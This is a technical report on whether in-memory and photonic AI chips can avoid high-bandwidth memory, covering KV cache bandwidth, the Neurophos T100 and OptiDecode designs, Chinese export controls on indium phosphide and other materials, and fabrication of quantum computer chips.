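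## Whether in-memory and photonic chips can do without high-bandwidth memory

A denser array multiplies faster, but a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for memory. A language model produces one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, a conventional chip must reread all the weights the model uses (its active weights) from memory. In-memory chips avoid these reads, but photonic chips generally don't, because their arrays hold only a tiny part of a large model.

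### How much bandwidth a language model needs

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB. Generating 50 tokens a second for one user means reading all the weights 50 times a second, or 3.5 TB/s. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for several kinds of memory. The last two columns of the table show how much of each would supply 3.5 TB/s.

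| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Number needed | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 3 | 120 W |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 69 | 207 W |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 69 | 828 W |

LPDDR5 is a newer version of the phone memory in SpiNNaker2, whose chips supply only 6.4 GB/s of bandwidth each, so the job would take about 550 of them. The 69 LPDDR5 modules would hold 1.1 TB, nearly 16 times the size of the model, so they would be needed for their bandwidth rather than their capacity. Wiring all 69 to one chip would be impractical, so a designer would have to spread the model over many chips, which would have to exchange results at every layer.

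If an operator batches requests from 32 users so that they share each read of the weights, the same 3.5 TB/s yields 1,600 tokens a second. Prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt, needs even less bandwidth per token because each weight read can serve thousands of tokens, so its speed usually depends on arithmetic. Memory is the bottleneck in the next stage, decoding, when the model writes its answer.

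### The KV cache

Batching helps much less with attention. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To generate the next token, the layer compares a third list, the query, with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then combines their values according to how well each key matches the query. The chip stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and reads the whole cache for every new token.

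Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that a 128,000-token conversation adds a 42 GB cache to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, or about a third of a megabyte per token with 16-bit numbers. Each user has a separate cache, so attention stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). The table combines Singh's figure with 8-bit weights and 50 tokens a second for each user.

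| Users | Reading weights | Reading KV caches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 TB/s | 2.1 TB/s | 5.6 TB/s |
| 8 | 3.5 TB/s | 16.8 TB/s | 20.3 TB/s |
| 32 | 3.5 TB/s | 67.2 TB/s | 70.7 TB/s |

These are very long conversations. At 4,000 tokens each, the caches of 32 users would add only about 2.1 TB/s. Software can also shrink the cache by using fewer bits or dropping some tokens, though Singh notes that each method reduces quality somewhat.

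### Weights that stay in place and weights that stream in

IBM's Hermes chip never has to reload its weights, but it can hold only 64 × 256 × 256 of them, about 4.2 million. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 16,700 chips. Le Gallo and colleagues report that each chip measures 12 by 12 mm, so the model would take up 2.4 square metres of silicon, or about 38 wafers even if every chip worked. One Nvidia H100 can hold the same model in its 80 GB of HBM.

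The Hermes system would have far more computing power than one user could use. In the accurate mode, its chips would peak at a combined 270,000 TOPS or so. A token takes about 140 billion operations, so the system could in theory produce 1.9 million tokens a second, enough for 38,000 users at 50 tokens a second each. In-memory computing relieves the shortage of memory bandwidth but creates a shortage of memory capacity, and the system would make economic sense only with a very large number of users.

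Denser cells make this much more practical. Mythic's 40 nm flash chip has about 80 million cells, so about 880 chips could hold the model if each weight takes one cell. TetraMem's planned 12 nm chip, which would store 64 million 4-bit weights in resistive memory, would take about 1,100. The flash system is the most plausible way to hold a large model without HBM using chips made on a mature line, but nobody has shown that a model this large would stay accurate on it.

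Lightmatter's photonic processor has four 128 × 128 arrays, which hold 65,536 weights. To run the 70-billion-weight model, it would have to fill its arrays about 1.07 million times for every token. At 50 tokens a second with 8-bit weights, it would have to load 3.5 TB/s, the same as a digital chip. Sharing each load among many users gives it no advantage over a GPU, which can do the same. Small arrays also generate extra traffic, because the processor has to store partial sums between loads.

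Nick Harris, who runs Lightmatter, acknowledges that moving data would still limit efficiency even if computing used almost no energy. He calls a scalable replacement for DRAM an unsolved problem. Lightmatter now sells optical links for moving data, so he has a commercial reason to stress the limits of data movement, but the bandwidth calculations support his point.

### Why the cache is hard to keep in an array

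An in-memory chip writes its weights once and then reads them for months, but the KV cache changes constantly. Singh's figure implies that each token adds about 160,000 numbers to the cache of Llama 3 70B, or 8 million numbers a second for one user at 50 tokens a second. A prompt of 128,000 tokens would add 21 billion numbers before the answer begins.

Programming phase-change and resistive cells with repeated pulses is too slow for the key-value (KV) cache, and flash would wear out. If a new request overwrote the cache every 20 seconds, a flash cell would reach its limit of 100,000 writes after about 23 days. Each new entry also adds programming noise, which causes errors. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) proposes keeping the most sensitive tokens in digital hardware and the rest in analog arrays.

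Attention is also a substantial share of the computation. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) reports that multiplications by fixed weights make up 95 percent of operations in older kinds of neural network, but only 65 percent in transformers, the type behind language models, when processing 512 tokens. That 65 percent share falls further as the text gets longer.

In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) propose a different cell for the cache. Their gain cell stores each number as charge on a capacitor, and a separate transistor turns the capacitor's voltage into a current without draining the charge. Writing takes a 10-nanosecond pulse, and the cell doesn't wear out quickly. One array compares the query with the keys and sends its output directly to a second array that combines the values, without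 power-hungry ADCs in between.

In simulation, the design computed attention up to 100 times faster than GPUs and used up to 100,000 times less energy. Manea later gave the energy saving as up to 10,000 times, in the review by Ulmann and colleagues. Leroux and colleagues adapted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to the design, which stores 3-bit values and attends to only the latest 1,024 tokens in each layer.

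The charge also leaks away, and the silicon version of the cell loses most of it within about 5 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, an entry that stays in use for 1,024 tokens has to last about 20 seconds. Cells made with other semiconductors hold their charge for up to several seconds, so at that speed they would need refreshing too. Refreshing an analog value is harder than refreshing a bit because every copy adds a little error. The design would suit a machine that generates text much faster, but that machine would still need somewhere to store its weights.

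Ferroelectric capacitors may eventually solve the leakage problem. According to *FCDC* (2026), some stacked ferroelectric arrays for the KV cache have switched quickly, had high endurance and kept their data without power. Those arrays mainly store the cache, and *FCDC* investigates whether such cells could also do the arithmetic.

### Neurophos's T100

Neurophos plans to use its very small modulators in the Tulkas T100, a photonic chip with a much larger array. The company's chief executive, Patrick Bowen, described three chips in one package in an *EE Times* interview that the market research firm Yole Group reposted. A silicon photonics chip turns the inputs into light, and mirrors direct this light onto a neighbouring chip. That chip's surface, called a metasurface, is covered with modulators smaller than the light's wavelength. The modulators hold the weights, and the light they reflect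 carries the products back to the photonics chip. The third chip is digital and contains control logic, SRAM and circuits for the non-linear functions.

Bowen gave the interview before the company announced the T100. He said the metasurface chip could use standard transistor processes at 28 nm and below, so a mature production line might be able to make it. Light reaches all the modulators directly from above, which avoids much of the loss that limits arrays of waveguides.

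The T100's array measures about 1,000 × 1,000 and occupies 25 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors*. Peddie's *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power* lists a target of 470 petaFLOPS (470,000 TOPS) with 4-bit numbers at 1 to 2 kilowatts. The chip would have 768 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 20 TB/s, which matches the capacity and bandwidth of 16 of the fastest HBM3E stacks. Even with the largest HBM4 stacks, the T100 would need 12, while Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each use eight.

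It is not clear how the chip would reach its claimed speed. A 1,024 × 1,024 array at the planned 56 GHz performs about 117 petaFLOPS, a quarter of the claimed speed. Using several wavelengths at once might explain the rest. XPU.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* reports 2,000 petaFLOPS for a server with eight of the processors, or 250 per processor.

At 470 petaFLOPS and its planned bandwidth of 20 TB/s, the T100 would have to use each 4-bit weight about 5,900 times per read to keep its array busy. A GPU has to use each 8-bit weight only about 200 to 450 times, based on the ratios of speed to bandwidth in *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, 2026). To match even the upper end of that range, the T100 would need about 260 TB/s, or 13 times its planned bandwidth. A photonic chip that computes faster therefore needs more HBM to generate text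 at full speed. The T100 would have only slightly more bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin, which has 19.2 TB/s, and would probably perform about as well in decoding.

Slow weight changes may cause a second bottleneck. Bowen said in the early interview that the metasurface could switch about a million times a second. At that rate, an array of a million weights would take about 67 milliseconds to load all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model in turn, limiting each user to 15 tokens a second. The array would also take in only 0.5 TB/s of 4-bit weights, a fortieth of the HBM's bandwidth. Neurophos has probably either sped up the switching or reserved most of the bandwidth for other data, such as the KV cache.

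These limits matter less in prefill, where a long prompt or several prompts together can provide enough tokens to reuse each weight thousands of times. According to TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing*, the first T100s will focus on prefill, and Bowen envisions placing them next to racks of GPUs. There, the T100 could do more arithmetic per HBM stack than a GPU, and with big enough batches it might manage with slower memory. But prefill also creates the KV cache, and the GPUs that generate the text would still need HBM to read it.

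The company's job advertisements suggest that the electronics will also depend on leading-edge fabs. In *Physical Design / Implementation Lead* (2026), Neurophos asks for experience at 7 to 3 nm in its digital design team and strongly prefers TSMC's 3 nm process. *CAD/EDA Manager* (2026) covers analog and mixed-signal design on TSMC's 3 and 2 nm processes, which use EUV. Neither advertisement names the T100, so the first version could use an older process, but the company is preparing for the newest processes.

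The T100's performance figures are still projections. According to a third advertisement, Neurophos' *Senior Modeling Architect, Performance Benchmarking* (2026), the company produces its T100 benchmark numbers using models, simulations and measurements of competitors' hardware. TechRadar reports that engineers were testing a proof-of-concept chip and that the company expected full production in mid-2028, with first shipments in the thousands.

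### Optics for decoding

Bagchi and colleagues, two of whom work for the British optical computing firm Lumai, propose using optics in decoding as well. Their OptiDecode design stores each layer's inputs instead of the keys and values computed from them. These inputs take up half as much memory in models with standard multi-head attention, so the chip reads half as much from HBM. But it has to recompute every old key and value for each new token.

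For a model layer with 12,288 inputs, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can read one token's inputs in 1.54 nanoseconds but takes 121 nanoseconds to recompute the token's key and value. The optical system can recompute them as fast as the memory supplies inputs because all tokens use the same weights, which stay on the optical tiles. In simulations of models with 30 billion to 175 billion parameters and 32,000-token contexts, OptiDecode computed attention 1.92 to 1.99 times as fast as an ideal GPU with the same HBM bandwidth.

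The gain can't exceed a factor of two, and the required optics are large. Each 2,048 × 2,048 tile holds 4.2 million weights, the same as a Hermes chip, so a layer of this size needs 72 tiles. Loading new weights is slow because tiny mirrors must move and settle. OptiDecode also depends on HBM by design, and faster HBM requires more optics, since one wavelength is enough for today's Blackwell bandwidth but Rubin's would need three.

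Many newer models would gain nothing from storing each layer's inputs instead of its keys and values, because they save memory by sharing keys and values among several attention heads. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 inputs each, which take up 1.3 MB per token at 16 bits. Its keys and values take up a quarter of that, so storing the inputs would quadruple the traffic.

### The supply of HBM

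Companies whose hardware needs HBM have to compete for it with GPU makers. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025. Memory prices in general surged in 2026.

A Chinese version of the T100 would face a much worse shortage, because American controls restrict imports and, as of November 2026, no Chinese company made HBM in volume. The tallest stacks contain 16 memory dies, so 1,000 chips like the T100 would need 192,000 to 256,000 good dies. If the yield of 20 to 30 percent that Reuters reported for CXMT's HBM3E applies to individual dies, CXMT would have to make 640,000 to 1.3 million dies, not counting losses in stacking.

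### Designs without HBM

The American firms Cerebras and Groq built very large chips to keep whole models in SRAM, but language models outgrew them, and Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external DRAM. At six transistors per bit, 70 GB of SRAM takes about 3.4 trillion transistors. With nothing but memory on them, that would take roughly 35 maximum-size dies at the density of SMIC's N+3 process and over 110 at the density of Intel's 14 nm Loihi, so an SRAM-only system needs more silicon on older nodes. Area also limits analog SRAM chips. Le Gallo and colleagues estimate that existing designs can't hold more than about 10 MB of weights in a reasonable area.

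Read-only memory is denser because the manufacturer builds the weights into the chip, but this means a new model requires a new chip. *BitROM* (2025) describes such a design for models with billions of weights, each with only three possible values. It keeps part of the KV cache in DRAM on the same chip. That DRAM normally needs refreshing every 64 milliseconds, but the chip reads that part of the cache at every token, which refreshes it.

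Stacked flash is a more flexible way to store weights. Ma and Patterson describe high-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk proposed and SK Hynix later helped to develop. One stack would hold 512 GB, more than ten times the capacity of an HBM4 stack, and supply about 1.6 TB/s, as much as HBM4. But reads take microseconds and frequent writing wears the flash out, so the KV cache would have to stay in DRAM. In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated flash as a GPU's main memory for both weights and the KV cache. It allowed larger batches on fewer GPUs, but only if the flash could be read about as fast as HBM and survive many more writes than it does now.

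Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are especially suited to dense memory. A model that uses 70 billion of its 700 billion weights per token needs the same bandwidth for one user as a 70-billion-weight model, but ten times the capacity. An in-memory chip has to store the unused weights too, though they draw little power when idle. *ThAME* (2026) puts the experts in dense ferroelectric memory and runs attention in stacked DRAM. It needs the DRAM because the KV cache changes with every token.

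China's Cambricon already uses LPDDR in its commercial MLU370 accelerators, according to *ODMA* (2025). LPDDR works well when a chip reads long runs of data in order, but it loses much of its bandwidth on small, scattered reads, which are common when software spreads a KV cache over memory in pages. d-Matrix, which also works on stacked DRAM, combines LPDDR with digital in-memory computing, which does exact arithmetic inside SRAM arrays.

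Analog chips fare poorly on the same-line test here. If each of the 880 flash chips had one LPDDR5 module for the KV cache, the modules would together supply about 45 TB/s, enough for 21 users with 128,000-token conversations. But 880 digital chips from a 28 nm line, with one module each, could keep the weights in LPDDR5 and read the entire model about 640 times a second. The digital chips would have less bandwidth left for the cache and would use more energy, and communication would slow both systems. Still, the digital system would also avoid HBM, EUV and leading-edge fabs, and it could load a new model in seconds.

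Stacking DRAM directly on logic offers much more bandwidth per chip. *A Super Memory Processing Unit Based on 3D Stacking and Hybrid Bonding* (Zhao, Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes a Chinese design with 2 TB/s, enough for 28 tokens a second from the 70-billion-weight model. The 6.4 TB/s specified for Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 would allow about 91 tokens a second if the model could fit in the stacked memory of one chip or several together. Ma and Patterson warn that stacks are hard to cool, but point out that a chip for decoding can run its logic slowly because it does little arithmetic for each byte it reads. There is therefore much less reason to add a photonic core, whose main advantage is fast arithmetic.

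## Trade data on the special materials these chips need

Photonic and in-memory chips use some materials that ordinary processors use little or none of. China produces most of the world's supply of several of them, and since 2023 it has begun requiring licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony, tellurium and indium. A chip that avoids EUV and HBM may therefore need a different scarce input, which China can restrict more easily than the United States can.

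In the table, "licence" means that exporters in China need government approval. "Ban suspended" means that China has suspended its ban on exports to the United States until 27 January 2027.

| Material | Use | Main producers | Chinese controls | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indium phosphide | Lasers | Sumitomo and JX (Japan), AXT (American, plants in China), Vital (China) | Licence since February 2025 | Some gallium arsenide lasers |
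| Gallium arsenide | Short-range lasers | AXT and others; China for the gallium | Licence since August 2023; ban suspended | Indium phosphide at some wavelengths |
| Germanium | Photodetectors | China, Belgium, Canada, Germany | Licence since August 2023; ban suspended | Indium phosphide detectors |
| Silicon-on-insulator wafers | Waveguides | Soitec (France), Shin-Etsu (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan) | Outside the metal controls | Silicon nitride for some parts |
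| Thin-film lithium niobate | Fast modulators | NanoLN (China) | Outside the metal controls | Silicon, barium titanate |
| Barium titanate | Fast modulators | A few specialist developers | Outside the metal controls | Silicon, lithium niobate |
| Germanium-antimony-tellurium | Phase-change memory | China leads in all three elements | Licences since 2023, 2024 and 2025; ban on the first two suspended | RRAM, flash |
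| Hafnium and tantalum oxides | RRAM | France and the United States (hafnium), Congo (tantalum ore) | Outside the metal controls | Each other |

### Why silicon photonics needs indium phosphide

A semiconductor laser emits light when electrons drop to a lower energy level. In silicon, an electron must also change its momentum, which happens so rarely that nearly all the energy turns into heat. Indium phosphide (InP) doesn't have this restriction. 许 points out in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻* that the silicon photonics platforms of Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco all need InP lasers for this reason. InP itself emits at about 925 nm, which silicon absorbs, so laser makers grow thin layers of related compounds on an InP wafer, and these layers emit at the longer wavelengths that silicon photonics uses.

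Indium phosphide wafers are hard to make. 半导体行业观察's *磷化铟，再发预警* (2026) describes how manufacturers heat indium and phosphorus under high pressure until they react, melt the product again, and slowly pull a single crystal from it. A layer of liquid boron oxide keeps the phosphorus from escaping. Manufacturers then slice and polish the crystal, which is brittle and prone to defects.

A six-inch indium phosphide (InP) wafer costs about $4,000, some 70 percent more than in 2024, according to Yole Group estimates reported in Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics*. At a typical thickness, the wafer contains about 45 grams of indium. The US Geological Survey's yearly summary *Indium* (Crangle, 2026) gives a 2025 price of about $380 per kilogram, so the indium in the wafer is worth about $17.

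Indium itself is not the bottleneck. China refined 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes in 2025, and its exports of the unprocessed metal in September were 72 percent lower than a year earlier. But American imports held steady at 220 tonnes, and the US price rose only from $351 to between $370 and $390 per kilogram. Refineries outside China produced about 330 tonnes and had capacity for 585.

### The shortage of wafers and lasers

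The controls had a much stronger effect on finished wafers. China's February 2025 rules cover InP, along with the indium compounds used to grow laser layers and the related production technology, according to *The Material Crunch* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). AXT, an American company with its plants in China, received its first InP export permits only in late June 2025. Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* puts the company's InP revenue for that quarter at $3.6 million. It was $13.1 million in the next quarter.

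Demand from AI data centres then made InP scarce even for customers with permits. James (2026) reports in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* that two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, hold most of the world's InP manufacturing capacity and that Nvidia invested $2 billion in each. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said his company's shipments were more than 30 percent below what customers wanted and predicted a worse shortage than the one in memory chips.

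Hurlston's suppliers' accounts support him, although he sells lasers and has an interest in making them sound scarce. AXT's indium phosphide (InP) revenue reached $54.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. Its order backlog grew from over $100 million to more than $500 million in that quarter, and its gross margin was 56 percent, up from 22 percent a year earlier. The company rations its wafers among all its customers. Lumentum has paid it $43.5 million in advance to reserve wafers under a contract that runs to the end of 2031.

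The world's nominal capacity for InP wafers is about twice demand, but usable wafers are still scarce. Yole's analysts attribute the shortage to wafers that fall short of specification, are held up by export licences, or are promised under long-term contracts. *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reports that China had eased some substrate controls by August 2026 but that the shortage was still severe. The market remained tight in late November, according to *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026).

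Suppliers plan to make more wafers. AXT plans to double its capacity again in 2027, Sumitomo aims to triple its output between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2028, and JX has committed about $760 million to expand seven- to tenfold. Vital's project in Quzhou should add 3 million substrates a year by 2029. Yole expects the supply gap to take two to three years to close. Han (2026), in *InP substrates emerge as strategic asset*, sees an opening for Taiwanese companies in the meantime.

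Photonic computers would need few wafers by comparison. Lightmatter's processor uses 1.6 watts of light, which requires at least 16 lasers of 100 milliwatts each. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s would take 1.5 million processors, and therefore 24 million lasers. If each laser occupies 0.5 mm², a six-inch wafer holds about 35,000, so making them would take about 680 wafers if every laser worked, or 3,400 if only a fifth did. At $4,000 each, 3,400 wafers would cost less than $14 million.

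Finished lasers would be harder to get than wafers. According to 许, Hurlston said that Nvidia and the large cloud companies want hundreds of millions of lasers, and the research firm SemiAnalysis considers continuous-wave lasers especially scarce. These lasers emit steady light, and a separate modulator encodes the data. Most photonic processors work the same way, so a photonic computing start-up would have to compete for these lasers with makers of optical links, who have already paid for capacity.

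Yang (2026), in *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*, calls InP irreplaceable in fibre-optic photonics. That is slightly too strong, since developers have made 1,310 nm lasers by growing tiny crystals called quantum dots on gallium arsenide. Switching to these lasers would do little to reduce dependence on China, because Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium.

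### Phase-change memory and the Chinese export rules

China has introduced export licensing for all three elements in IBM's phase-change alloy. Germanium came first, in August 2023 (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). China announced the rule for antimony in August 2024 (Klochko, 2026, *Antimony*), and it took effect that September. Tellurium followed in February 2025, in the same announcement as indium. A tellurium licence typically takes 45 days, and exporters need a new one whenever the recipient or the intended use changes (Flanagan, 2026, *Tellurium*).

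In December 2024, the second clause of China's Announcement No. 46 barred, in principle, exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. In November 2025, China suspended this clause until 27 November 2026. Three days before the suspension was due to lapse, the Ministry of Commerce extended it to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

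American companies can therefore buy the three metals from China again, but they still need licences because the suspension applies only to the ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the announcement's first clause, which prohibits exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes, also remains in force. Tellurium and indium were never part of the ban, so their licensing rules are unchanged. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) link the two-month extension to the timing of the current trade truce, which suggests that China is keeping the ban as a bargaining tool.

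While in force, the ban raised prices more than it cut off supplies. American imports of germanium metal fell by 67 percent in 2025, to 7,000 kilograms, but imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55 percent, to 17,000 kilograms. Tolcin thinks buyers were stocking up on Canadian material before possible tariffs. The price of germanium metal in Europe rose from $3,150 per kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 in October. Antimony cost an average of $25 a pound in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, yet American imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 to 39,000 tonnes.

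### How much material a chip uses

Price rises on this scale hardly matter to a chipmaker. IBM's Hermes chip measures 144 mm². A 100 nm film of the alloy covering the whole chip, far more than its memory cells need, would weigh about 0.09 milligrams. The same film on a whole 300 mm wafer would weigh 44 milligrams, and its metals would cost about 4 cents at 2025 prices.

A factory that processed a million such wafers a year and wasted nine-tenths of the alloy would use about 440 kilograms of it annually, including 270 kilograms of tellurium. Refineries outside China produced about 230 tonnes of tellurium in 2025 and could have produced about 70 more. The factory would also need about 60 kilograms of germanium, equal to a quarter of a percent of US imports that year, and 100 kilograms of antimony, of which mines worldwide produce roughly 100,000 tonnes a year.

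Photonic chips with phase-change weights need even less of the alloy. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume crossbar cells of 500 µm² each, so a 100 × 100 array would contain at most 3 micrograms at the same thickness.

Photodetectors also need very little germanium. A layer 500 nm thick over an entire 300 mm wafer would weigh 0.19 grams and cost about a dollar, and real detectors cover only small spots. The 36,000 photonic wafers needed to match 100,000 H100s would contain less than 7 kilograms. The US government's stockpile plan for fiscal 2025 allowed for the sale of up to 5,000 kilograms of germanium.

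A chipmaker could therefore store several years' supply of these metals on a shelf. Purification is the weak point, because fabs buy the alloy as very pure discs that they have tested for their own process. If a supplier of those discs lost its licence, a fab might need months to approve another supplier, but it wouldn't have to wait for a new mine to open.

Bulk users of the metals are more exposed. American companies held 3,400 kilograms of gallium at the end of 2025, about two months' use. Schnebele estimates that plants outside China, Japan and Russia could still produce 100,000 kilograms a year, more than five times American consumption, but they produced none in 2025. Germany and Hungary stopped producing gallium about a decade ago. An antimony mine opened in Montana in 2025, and another company broke ground in Idaho.

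RRAM is the least exposed to material shortages. Its oxide films are usually a few nanometres thick, and even a 10 nm layer of tantalum oxide over a 300 mm wafer would weigh only about 6 milligrams. Congo mined about 1,300 of the world's 2,500 tonnes of tantalum in 2025, according to USGS data, and prices rose 90 percent in early 2026 after a landslide at a Congolese mine (*Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears*). Neither the concentrated supply nor the price rise would much affect a chipmaker using so little. Hafnium oxide poses even less of a problem, because fabs already use it as the gate insulator in most logic chips at 28 nm and below. The United States gets 54 percent of its imported unwrought hafnium from Germany and 21 percent from China, according to USGS's *Zirconium and Hafnium* (2026).

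### Wafers for waveguides and modulators

Silicon-on-insulator and lithium niobate wafers are scarcer than the elements in them. Soitec, the French market leader in silicon-on-insulator wafers, implants hydrogen just below the surface of one silicon wafer and bonds it to a second wafer with oxide in between. Heating splits the first wafer along the hydrogen layer and leaves a thin, uniform film of silicon on the oxide. Shin-Etsu and GlobalWafers also make these wafers, as does Shanghai's Simgui, which produces 200 mm ones with Soitec's technology. So a 200 mm photonics line like the one in Xi'an can buy wafers within China, but a 300 mm line probably depends more on foreign suppliers. Deposited silicon nitride waveguides don't need silicon-on-insulator or lithium niobate wafers because they work on ordinary silicon ones.

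Manufacturers slice lithium niobate films from a crystal in much the same way. NanoLN, in Jinan, China, is the best-known commercial supplier. If each six-inch wafer used up a whole half-millimetre slice of crystal, it would take about 26 grams of niobium, and the CHIPX line's 12,000 wafers a year would take about 310 kilograms. The United States alone used 9,900 tonnes of niobium in 2025, mostly for uses such as steel, according to USGS's *Niobium (Columbium)* (2026).

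There is hardly any measurable trade in barium titanate for photonic chips. Liu and colleagues count it among the emerging materials for photonic computing, and developers grow it as a thin film on silicon. Its ingredients are common, and the electronics industry already uses large amounts of it in capacitors.

### Who depends on whom

Indium phosphide (InP) is the only material here whose supply could seriously delay a photonic computer, and China and the West each control part of that supply. Wang (2026), in *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers*, puts China's share at only about 10 percent of finished substrates but over 70 percent of primary indium. The 10 percent probably excludes AXT's plants in China because an American company owns them. Those plants are still subject to Chinese export rules, so China can hold back more wafers than its own companies make.

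Chinese buyers have an advantage with AXT because shipments within China don't need an export licence. AXT's sales to Chinese laser makers more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and China accounted for over half of the company's revenue in the second quarter. AXT's Beijing subsidiary is raising between $285 million and $545 million to expand, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT raises private equity financing of up to $545m in Tongmei*. The Chinese company Vertilite has announced an InP laser factory worth about $750 million.

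AXT also rations its Chinese customers, and Western companies lead in finished lasers. But if Chinese and American companies both switched to photonic computing now, only the American ones would need Beijing's approval for part of their wafer supply. Phase-change memory would give China much less leverage, because a Western fab could get the few hundred kilograms of metal it needs each year from Canada, Japan or Belgium.

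## Supply chains for quantum computers

Many quantum computers need helium-3, a gas of which the world produces only 3 or 4 kilograms a year. This makes them more vulnerable to shortages than a chipmaker that uses a few milligrams of germanium per wafer, which can keep producing through almost any shortage. Other quantum computers need lasers that emit very pure light, which come from a small group of specialist firms. Most quantum chips are easy to print, except for silicon spin qubits, which Intel and imec now make with EUV.

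| Qubit | Chip and lithography | Fabs | Cooling | Optics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | Junctions about 100 nm across; 365 or 193 nm light, or electron beam | IBM's line in Albany, imec, Fraunhofer, SkyWater | About 10 millikelvin, with helium-3 | None |
| Silicon spins | Gates 50 to 100 nm apart; EUV, or DUV with electron beam | Intel, imec, CEA-Leti | 10 millikelvin to about 1 kelvin | None |
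| Trapped ions | Electrodes micrometres wide; old lithography | Sandia, Infineon | Room temperature or a few kelvin | Narrow-linewidth lasers |
| Neutral atoms | No qubit chip | None | Room-temperature vacuum chamber | Narrow-linewidth lasers, light modulators, cameras |
| Photons | Waveguides hundreds of nanometres wide; DUV | GlobalFoundries | Usually 1 to 4 kelvin, for the detectors | Light sources and switches on the chip |

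### Superconducting qubits

A superconducting qubit is a small circuit with a capacitor and a Josephson junction. The junction is two pieces of superconducting metal, usually aluminium, separated by an oxide barrier about a nanometre thick. Pairs of electrons tunnel through the barrier without resistance. The junction spaces the circuit's energy levels unevenly, so a microwave pulse of the right frequency can move the circuit between its two lowest levels without reaching the third.

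Josephson junctions are typically about 100 nm in size, according to *Advances in Josephson Junction Materials and Processes Toward Practical Quantum Computing* (Kim, Jang et al., 2025). Laboratories usually draw them with an electron beam, which can make features as small as 7 nm but works slowly. They then evaporate aluminium onto the chip from one angle, let in oxygen to form the barrier, and add more aluminium from another angle. Kim and colleagues point out that the electron beam isn't essential, because DUV machines can print features of about 100 nm.

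Fabs have made superconducting qubits without EUV lithography for years. *Development of transmon qubits solely from optical lithography on 300mm wafers* (Foroozani, Hobbs and colleagues, 2019) describes using 193 nm light to print 220 nm lines at SUNY Polytechnic in Albany, New York. IBM said in November 2025 that it was now making its quantum processors mainly on a 300 mm line in the same city, and that the move had at least halved the time it took to build each new one. SkyWater, a Minnesota foundry that specialises in mature nodes, makes the chips for D-Wave's quantum annealers, machines for optimisation problems. The chips' niobium wiring is about 250 nm wide.

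Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation used even older equipment. *CMOS-Compatible, Wafer-Scale Processed Superconducting Qubits Exceeding Energy Relaxation Times of 200us* (2025) describes eight 200 mm wafers on which Fraunhofer patterned the circuits with 365 nm light, which leading fabs relied on in the early 1990s. About 99.7 percent of the junctions had no short circuit or break.

*Advanced CMOS manufacturing of superconducting qubits on 300 mm wafers* (Van Damme, Massar and colleagues, 2024) describes qubits made at imec with 193 nm immersion lithography. Of 400 qubits cooled to 10 millikelvin, 393 worked, or 98.25 percent. That yield is low for a large processor. If failures are independent, only 17 percent of chips with 100 such qubits would be free of faults. On the same assumption, even Fraunhofer's 99.7 percent yield, measured in a less demanding test at room temperature, would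 leave only 5 percent of chips with 1,000 junctions free of faults.

Qubits also have to be made consistently. The current that a junction can carry depends exponentially on the thickness of its barrier, and the qubit's frequency depends on that current. On a single imec die, differences in the barrier made junction resistance vary by about 4.5 percent, which shifts the frequency by half as much, or about 110 MHz for a 5 GHz qubit. Designers often set the frequencies of neighbouring qubits about that far apart, so an error of this size can make two qubits respond to the same pulse. For junctions more than about 270 nm on a side, the barrier caused more of the variation than the junction's area did, so sharper lithography would do little to reduce it.

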